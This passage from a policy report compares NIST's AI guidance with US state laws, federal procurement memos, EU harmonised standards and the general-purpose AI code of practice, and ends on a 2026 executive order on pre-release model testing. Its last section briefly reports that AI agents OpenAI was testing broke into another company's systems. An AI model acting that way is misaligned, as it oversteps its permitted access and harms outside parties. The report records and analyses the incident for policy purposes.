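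The results from NIST's own testing unit do not show whether developers followed the GenAI Profile, because its agreements with them are for testing models. A developer could ignore the profile and still have a model that does well in these tests, or carry out every action in it and still produce a dangerous model.

Some outside groups compare developers' frameworks with each other or with European rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared the frameworks of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI with the safety and security measures in the EU's code of practice. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so it is likely to judge them strictly. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical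 thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. It credited Anthropic with commitments to outside audits.

NIST could have helped with these problems, but its advice on thresholds and outside evaluators left the details to each company. The institute also attributes the fuller frameworks to laws rather than to guidance that had been available for two years.

### What developers want from standards

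Trade groups such as SIIA asked for flexibility when they commented on NIST's drafts. Large developers have since asked governments to make their rules consistent. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the requirements of similar governments. It said it intended to sign the EU's code of practice and had formally committed to evaluations with NIST's testing unit. A company in OpenAI's position can save money by preparing one set of tests and records for several governments. OpenAI later did this with a framework it wrote for both California and the EU.

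Google and OpenAI have also supported some outside checks. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a new body that would promote standards for the most capable models and oversee yearly independent audits of developers' procedures. The standards would build on efforts such as Google DeepMind's safety framework. Google would then be audited, which it is not under NIST's guidance, but it would have an early advantage over competitors whose practices differ from its own. Audits of procedures would also have the same limits as an ISO certificate.

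OpenAI supports Appia, a project to turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outsiders can use to assess models, infrastructure and applications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls this kind of checking a "critical missing trust layer", which fairly describes what NIST's documents lacked. For example, to turn the GenAI Profile's advice on release thresholds into a criterion, Appia would have to specify which tests a developer must run, and either set the threshold or decide how an assessor should judge the developer's own.

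## How laws, procurement rules and courts gave the guidance force

State legislatures have done more than federal agencies to attach legal consequences to NIST's AI guidance. Some have offered a legal defence to companies that follow it, and others have required developers to explain how they use standards in general.

| State law | What it refers to | Legal effect | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
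| Texas, 2025 | The GenAI Profile by name, or another recognised framework | Can form part of a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 | The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 by name, or another recognised framework | Would have formed part of a defence | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| California, 2025 | National and international standards, without naming NIST | Large developers must describe their approach to standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
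| New York, 2025, amended 2026 | The same, without naming NIST | The same, but "in detail" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, 2026 | The same, without naming NIST | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |

### The Texas defence

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* concluded that few entities would fall outside it.

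The prohibitions are narrow because most depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Worse results for one group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate.

Only the state attorney general can sue under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). The act sets penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, including for how a developer trains or tests it.

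Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through any of the following:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest GenAI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework

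The GenAI Profile matters to the defence only when a company finds a violation through an internal review. A company that finds one through red-teaming can use the defence without having read the profile. Carrying out every action in the profile is not enough if the company never notices the violation. The act is therefore much narrower than a general safe harbour for companies that follow NIST guidance.

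Another clause presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed NIST's guidance, and lets the state try to prove otherwise. The clause's effect is unclear because the act contains no general duty of reasonable care.

The Texas law also refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change part of a state law without a vote by the legislature. If NIST removed the profile's many actions on false or misleading content, companies in Texas would have less to comply with. For now, the most recent version appears to be the one from July 2024.

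### An example: a letting agency's chatbot

Suppose a letting agency in Houston uses a chatbot to answer people looking for a flat. An employee instructs it to steer applicants from certain countries away from some buildings. One of those applicants complains through the attorney general's website.

The attorney general can demand information about the system, including its known limitations, its safeguards and the measures the agency uses to evaluate it. If he decides that the agency broke the law, he must notify it in writing and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the agency uses that time to remove the instruction, document the fix and change its policies to prevent a repeat. Most companies would probably make these changes, so courts may have few chances to interpret the defence.

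This agency spends the 60 days insisting that the instruction was harmless, and the attorney general sues. To use the part of the defence that refers to NIST, the agency would have to show three things:

1. It discovered the violation.
2. It did so through an internal review.
3. It substantially complied with the GenAI Profile or another recognised framework.

A dated report from the agency's compliance team would be good evidence on the first two points if the team wrote it before the complaint. If the team started looking only after the attorney general's letter arrived, the state could argue that the agency learned of the violation from the letter. The agency might reply that the letter was itself feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred. A court could well reject that argument, because it would give almost every defendant a defense.

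The third point is harder to settle because the act does not define "substantially complies" and NIST did not rank its 212 actions. NIST expects organisations to skip actions that do not apply to them. Suppose the agency judges 120 to be relevant and has records showing it did 100 of those, or 83%. But one of the 20 it skipped was to test whether the chatbot treats some groups worse than others, which is the action most relevant to the case. A judge could count the actions, give more weight to those related to the violation, or ask whether the agency had made a serious effort overall.

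Even complete records might not settle the dispute. If the agency had tested for bias with only ten short conversations, the state could call the test worthless, and the agency could answer that NIST sets no minimum. Each side would probably hire an expert, and the court would have to decide how much testing was enough, a question NIST had left to the agency. The act also does not specify whether the agency must have complied when the employee added the instruction, when the team found it, or throughout.

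An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be easier to defend in court, since an outside auditor would already have checked the agency against the standard. But Texas does not list the frameworks it recognises, so the agency would still have to persuade the judge that ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies. The agency's safest course would have been to hire testers to pose as applicants from different countries, because if they had exposed the instruction, it would not have had to prove that it followed NIST's guidance.

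### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Companies that used these systems had to take reasonable care, and could show they had done so by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

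The act also contained a separate defence, which was stricter than the one in Texas. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company had to discover the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, and cure it. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with "the latest version" of the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that it needed both. Alternatively, it could follow another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove that it met these conditions.

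Colorado accepted red-teaming only as NIST defined or used the term, although NIST never finished its guidelines on the subject. The defence applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so it would not have helped a company against a private lawsuit under another law.

None of this took effect. The legislature first set enforcement to begin in February 2026, then moved the date to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to the website Compliance Hub. By then a working group created by the governor had proposed a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. LawFuel reports that the House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1.

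Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It requires companies to be open about automated decisions and gives consumers some rights, but drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the defences. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general will be able to seek up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

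Shook, Hardy & Bacon considered the loss of the defences less significant than it appears, because a company has less need to prove reasonable care once the law no longer requires it. But businesses that had organised their records around the AI RMF to prepare for Colorado's act lost the main legal reason for that work.

### Standards clauses for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus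 best practices".

This requirement is weaker than a duty to follow standards. A developer could comply by writing that it had studied the AI RMF and adopted none of it. The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised the law as requiring developers to describe how they have "incorporated" standards, which goes further than the text. A California State Assembly committee analysis more accurately states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The clause also leaves open whether the GenAI Profile, which NIST wrote without a consensus process, is a "national standard".

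The requirement to "comply with" a framework has more force. If a developer's framework promises to retest models after fine-tuning, as the GenAI Profile recommends, the developer must retest them. In New York, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million and later ones as much as $3 million, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Under this requirement, NIST's advice binds only developers that choose to include it in their frameworks.

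If a company promises to carry out particular actions from the profile, the attorney general can check whether it did, which gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's statement that the AI RMF "informed" its approach commits it to almost nothing.

New York's legislature justified its law by finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were publishing consistent and sufficient information. Section 1421 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle standards, so a passing mention of NIST should be harder to defend there than in California. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The law exempts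 companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). In the engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), an earlier version of the bill, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, which includes following the developer's own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary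 and a redacted report.

Auditors may therefore check whether the largest developers follow some of NIST's recommendations, but only those that a developer has put in its framework. If a company promised to run a weak test and ran it, an auditor would have no obvious ground for reporting a violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that the three acts together create "a de facto national compliance standard". That description fits what developers must publish, but not how safe their models must be, because each company still defines its own risk thresholds.

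### Federal guidance in place of state reports

California and New York also created a way for developers to satisfy part of their laws by following federal guidance. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" for this purpose if their reporting standards are at least as strict, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's act has an almost identical provision.

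A developer that opts in to the federal standard counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting duty as long as it meets that standard. If it falls short, it violates state law. This is the American provision closest to the European presumption of conformity, and it could make a voluntary NIST document binding on any company that opted in.

The GenAI Profile would probably not qualify, because it sets no reporting deadline. A future NIST guide on AI incidents might qualify if NIST included deadlines and said which events companies should report.

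The engrossed Illinois bill went further, because complying with a designated federal document would have satisfied the whole act. But the document would also have had to require independent audits, which NIST has only recommended.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, but the order does not cancel any of them. Only Congress or a court can do that, and neither had by June 2026, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance guide. The guide also mentions a Justice Department task force on AI litigation and a White House proposal from March.

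If Congress or the courts overrode these laws, the references to standards would lose their force too, though NIST's documents would not change. Texas companies would not need a defence against prohibitions that the state could not enforce, and California's developers could ignore their own frameworks without breaking state law. When Abbott signed the Texas law, the Governor's Office noted in his signing message that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and that it was unclear what federal law would eventually say.

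### Federal agencies' own AI

Biden's order gave the AI RMF more direct force inside the government. In section 10.1(b), he told OMB to set minimum practices for federal AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order listed practices "derived from" the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document. They included checking data quality, reducing discrimination, monitoring systems in use and offering human review of adverse decisions.

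In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, M-24-10, that required federal agencies to follow risk-management practices, drawn partly from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, when they used AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the likely impact of each system, test it under realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. From December 2024 they had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless they had an extension or a waiver. A second memo, M-24-18, covered purchasing, including the information agencies needed from suppliers to manage these risks.

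In April 2025, OMB replaced its earlier AI rules with M-25-21 and M-25-22, as Trump had ordered. The new rules apply to "high-impact" AI and keep many of the practices the old rules shared with the AI RMF, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight. OMB dropped separate duties to look for and reduce discriminatory results and to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision.

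These memos bind agencies, whereas the software attestation that OMB abolished in 2026 required a statement from the supplier. The memos affect companies through contracts. If an agency needs a developer's test results to complete its impact assessment, the developer has to provide them or risk losing the sale. But an agency can choose its own tests and decide what result is good enough, much as a company can under the AI RMF.

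### Courts, regulators and insurers

Guidance can also matter in an ordinary negligence case, even without an AI statute. The person suing has to show, among other things, that the company failed to take reasonable care. To decide this, courts often consider what other companies do and what experts recommend. An expert witness could use the GenAI Profile to argue that a careful developer would have retested its model after fine-tuning. A developer that did retest could use its records to argue that it took reasonable care.

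Following or ignoring NIST guidance would not by itself decide whether an AI company was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking reliable radios, although most of the industry did without them. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company careless even if it had followed NIST guidance and common industry practice. It could also excuse a company that had ignored NIST but used better methods.

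In a lawsuit, records made to follow NIST's guidance can help either side. The AI RMF lets an organisation document the risks it has decided not to measure. If one of those risks later injures someone, the plaintiff can use the document to show that the organisation knew about it. Lawyers may therefore advise organisations to write down less, which would make the framework less useful for managing risk.

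The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises compliance with the AI RMF takes a legal risk if it has only copied the framework's headings into a policy. If the claim is false, the regulator does not have to decide whether the guidance represents reasonable care.

Insurers could ask applicants whether they follow the AI RMF, and charge more or refuse cover for those that do not. The insurers would then have to decide, as a Texas judge would, how much work counts as following it.

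Law firms have predicted that courts and regulators will use NIST's AI guidance as a measure of reasonable care. It is unclear whether any have done so yet, and no well-known judgment, settlement or insurance policy uses it that way.

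## European harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives technical standards more legal weight than US law gives NIST's guidance. Companies must meet the Act's duties but can choose whether to follow the standards. If a company follows an officially cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and cited the first one in October 2026. By then, EU lawmakers had postponed the duties for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, partly because the standards were late. Europe still has no such standards for the most capable general-purpose models, so their developers can follow a voluntary code instead.

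### How a standard gains legal force

High-risk AI systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and those that act as safety components in products such as lifts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A technical standard gains legal force in five steps:

1. **The law sets requirements.** EU lawmakers wrote these in general terms. A high-risk system must, for example, have an appropriate level of accuracy.
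2. **The Commission requests standards.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It asks, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking them.
3. **Standards bodies write them.** CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Each draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, explains.
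4. **The Commission checks the result.** It reviews whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If so, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
5. **Providers get the presumption.** Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements covered.

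An authority can overturn the presumption with evidence that the system breaks the law. A provider may use its own methods, but then the presumption doesn't apply and the provider has to show that those methods meet the requirements.

Harmonised standards can also spare some manufacturers an outside inspection, because several EU product laws let a company assess its own product if it has applied them. For a product containing high-risk AI, the company can do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. The product remains high-risk whether or not the company assesses it itself (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

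### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act, *Common specifications* (2024), lets the Commission write technical rules itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that does not fit the request or does not protect fundamental rights well enough. The Commission can do this only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

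Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to avoid because a provider that uses another method must justify that the method is at least as good. The prospect of common specifications could therefore push a slow standards committee to finish its work.

The fallback did not prevent the delay, since common specifications were also late, according to the AI Act's 2026 amendment. To write them, the Commission would need much the same technical knowledge as the committee, and many of the people who have it were already working on the standards.

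### Missed deadlines and the first finished standard

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when the work began, so JTC 21 started without knowing the final requirements. In September 2024, the standards bodies reported significant delays.

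The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 to match the final law. It set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed. In October 2025, they adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts already active in the committee who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures also let the bodies skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry vote was positive.

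The first standard to get through the process was EN 18286, on quality management.

| Date | Step for EN 18286 | Named source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens, the first for any of the requested standards | Longterm Wiki, which copies a Commission page |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes | iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) |
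| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect | Digital Policy Alert |

Following EN 18286 gave companies no presumption of conformity before the standard's citation in October, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already called it a harmonised standard in July and claimed that it "changes everything".

A quality management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and records that a company uses to make sure its products comply with the law. EN 18286 covers how to govern and document an AI system from development onwards. It does not address how well a particular system performs, so a company could follow it and still sell an inaccurate hiring tool, just as a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still release a dangerous model.

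There is also some doubt about whether EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. For high-risk systems, Article 40 refers only to the requirements in one section of the Act, which covers subjects such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 17 is in the next section. The 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for both sections when it tells the Commission to request further standards, so lawmakers probably meant to include Article 17. A company that relies on EN 18286 in a dispute may still have to argue that the presumption applies.

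The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. The German edition of the draft on risk management dates from June 2026. If that standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around mid-2027.

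### The postponed duties

On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Lawmakers wrote that starting on the original date would raise companies' costs too much. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities, so finishing the standards on time might not have prevented the delay.

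The postponement has a lasting effect because systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after 2 December without meeting the new requirements. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to comply from the first day.

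If lawmakers had kept the original dates and let companies work out how to comply, many companies would have paid for tests and paperwork that a later standard made unnecessary, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed about what was good enough. Delaying the dates avoided these problems but left people without the Act's protection for longer.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

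Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 40 allows for harmonised standards for these models too, but according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Without a request, it cannot adopt common specifications for these models either. The first request took about three years and five months to produce a cited standard. At that pace, a request made in November 2026 would produce one in the spring of 2030.

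Until then, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 after about ten months of work. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic" risks. The AI Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

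Companies that had signed the code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but this does not create a presumption of conformity, as the 2026 amendment explicitly states. If the Commission questions a signatory about its safety tests, the company can show how it met the relevant commitment, and the Commission must then judge whether this is enough. If the company had followed a cited standard instead, the Commission would presume that it had complied and would need evidence to conclude otherwise.

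Under Commitment 8 of the code, a company must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI RMF similarly expects executives to take responsibility for AI risk, but the code is more specific. Even so, in October 2026 the European Commission published a separate report on how to interpret this one commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist and sets priorities for companies putting the commitment into practice.

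The code is voluntary, like NIST's guidance, but Meta, which refused to sign it, still has all its duties under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. A company that ignores the GenAI Profile doesn't have to show any federal agency an alternative.

### One developer under both systems

Suppose it is 2028 and a company in Atlanta sells a program that uses a language model to rank job applicants. The company follows NIST's GenAI Profile for its American customers. In Europe, where the program is a high-risk system, the Commission has cited standards for all the high-risk requirements, and the company follows them. A rejected applicant in the United States and another in Europe both complain that the program ranks women too low.

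The American applicant sues for discrimination. The company can show from its records that it tested the program for bias, as the profile recommends. Her lawyers can reply that the tests were weak, and since NIST set no minimum standard for such tests, the judge or jury decides how much weight to give the records. Careful testing may not excuse the company if the program did discriminate.

An American regulator would treat the records in much the same way, as evidence of care. It could act under discrimination or consumer law but could not penalise the company for departing from the profile. Following the profile might help the company in a state with a legal defence like the one in Texas.

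The European applicant complains to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. The company shows that it applied the cited standards, so the authority has to presume that the program meets the requirements those standards cover. If the standard on bias specifies a test and the company ran it properly, the authority can't reject the result just because it prefers a different test. But it can test the program itself. If it finds that the program consistently ranks women below equally qualified men, it can use this evidence to overturn the presumption and order the company to fix the program or take it off the market.

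The presumption would help the company less if the European applicant also sued for compensation. It applies to the requirements of the AI Act, while the court would have to decide whether someone had broken discrimination law. The company's compliance with the standards would be useful evidence, as compliance with the profile is in the United States, but would not settle the case.

The systems differ more if the company does not follow the whole text.

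| What the company does | NIST profile in the United States | Harmonised standards in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own methods | Owes NIST no explanation | Has to show that its methods meet the law |
| Follows only part of the text | Can say so, if it is honest about which part | Gets the presumption only for the requirements that part covers |
| Does nothing | Faces no penalty for ignoring NIST, though other laws still apply | Risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) |

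In October 2026, European harmonised standards could give a company a presumption of conformity for its quality management system at most. The duties those standards were meant to support would not apply for more than a year.

### NIST's plan for global standards

If both governments accepted the same international standards, this company could keep one set of records. In section 11(b) of the order, Biden asked for a plan to promote such standards. NIST published it in July 2024 as *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5).

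The order told the government to cover terminology, data handling, risk management, and ways to verify that AI systems are trustworthy. In the plan, NIST supported standards that companies, governments and researchers from many countries develop in open, private-sector bodies. It sorted possible subjects by how ready they were for standardisation. For example, shared terminology was urgent and ready, while other subjects needed more scientific work first. The distinction was sensible because standardising a poor test too early may encourage companies to rely on it for years.

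The plan created no incentive to follow the resulting standards, which would still be voluntary in the United States. NIST also had little time to carry out the plan under the order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, two days before a progress report to the president was due.

International standards do not automatically satisfy European law either. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base their standards on ISO or IEC texts unless these were compatible with the AI Act's definitions and aims. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, mainly covers how an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on risk, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

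Writing separate standards gave the European committee more control over the text but probably added to the delay. It also means a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to check what else EN 18286 requires. NIST's plan could reduce the duplication over time, since European committees can borrow good definitions and test methods from international work even when they reject the rest of a standard.

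### Criticisms of the European model

Delay is the most obvious problem. Because of the postponement, JTC 21's lateness made Europeans wait longer for legal protection, which is worse than companies losing some advice, as they did when NIST failed to finish its misuse-risk guidelines. Companies that would prefer not to have the law therefore have little reason to speed up work on the standards, although nothing in the record shows that any of them deliberately slowed it.

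Defenders of the process can reply that JTC 21 had to turn broad legal terms into tests for a new technology, and that a poor standard would be worse than a late one because companies could use it to claim compliance. The Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel". These points justify careful drafting, but they don't explain why the Commission set a deadline only ten weeks away for work that was already far behind.

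Industry influence is harder to measure, partly because outsiders can't easily find out who takes part. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a case about access to JTC 21's minutes and its experts' affiliations. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, and they benefit if the standard matches what they already do. The emergency drafting group may have increased this advantage, since it drew on experts who were already active.

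Europe has more safeguards against industry influence than NIST had in 2024. The public can comment, national bodies vote, and the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. JTC 21 also set up a group to help under-represented organisations take part, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. The Commission's review is probably the most important safeguard, because it doesn't depend on charities or trade unions attending every meeting. But it comes at the end, when sending a standard back would cause another long delay.

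Small companies may also struggle to apply the standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the standards' effects on them, with a focus on start-ups and smaller firms. A company with ten employees may need one of them to spend months on the requirements, while a large company already has a compliance department. The 2026 amendment partly addresses this by letting all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises, the smallest firms.

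Unlike NIST's documents, which are free, the European standards cost money to read. DIN (2026), the German standards body, listed the draft on risk management from €173.40, although the page now marks that draft as withdrawn. Ten documents at that price would cost about €1,700, which is little for a company selling high-risk AI but matters more to a student, a journalist or a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the company was supposed to do.

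Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work. Europe's highest court weakened the case for paywalls in March 2024, when it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. In its 2025 request, the Commission warns CEN and CENELEC that people may ask for the AI standards under EU rules on access to documents. That would help someone who knows how to file a request, but it's less convenient than downloading NIST's documents from its website.

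### Criticisms of the American model

The main criticism of the American approach is that the guidance has no general legal duty behind it. An authority can still enforce the requirement behind a European standard when the standard is vague, but there is usually nothing else to enforce when an action in the GenAI Profile is vague. Discrimination and negligence laws may apply after someone is harmed, but they do not generally require a developer to assess its model's risks before release.

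Supporters of the American model can point out that NIST published its main documents within 270 days, while Europe took more than three years to cite a single standard. Companies could use the advice immediately and skip what didn't suit them. Some state laws have since added duties without waiting for technical standards.

The comparison is partly unfair to Europe, because NIST did not have to write anything precise enough for an authority to enforce. The code of practice is a closer match. It took about ten months, roughly as long as NIST's work under the order, and by August 2026 it was backed by enforceable duties. Europe has therefore shown that guidance for the most capable models can have legal backing without first going through a standards committee.

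## Pre-release testing, agent incidents and new voluntary practices, June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their most capable AI models. NIST has only an advisory role. In July, while agencies were still working out the details, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. NIST had published nothing that dealt directly with such a case. Six companies promised new safeguards in a White House accord on 29 September. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling similar incidents.

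### Executive Order 14409

On his first day back in office, Trump had cancelled Biden's requirement for developers to submit safety test results. According to CIO Dive, his administration reconsidered the government's role after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model good at finding flaws in software. An early version of the new order would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump dropped that version on 21 May, saying it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The signed version allows up to 30 days.

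The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to do two things:

- develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model"
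- design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model counts, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early

The NSA's director makes the determination, and the agencies must consult NIST's director and several White House officials. The May draft had left the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, out of the consultation, according to BGR.

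The 30 days end with the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August.

Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The scheme goes further than Biden's reporting requirement by letting government experts examine the model itself. However, the new assessments cover only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's compulsory reports also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

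The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. Trump also provided no new money. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, pointed out that his administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million.

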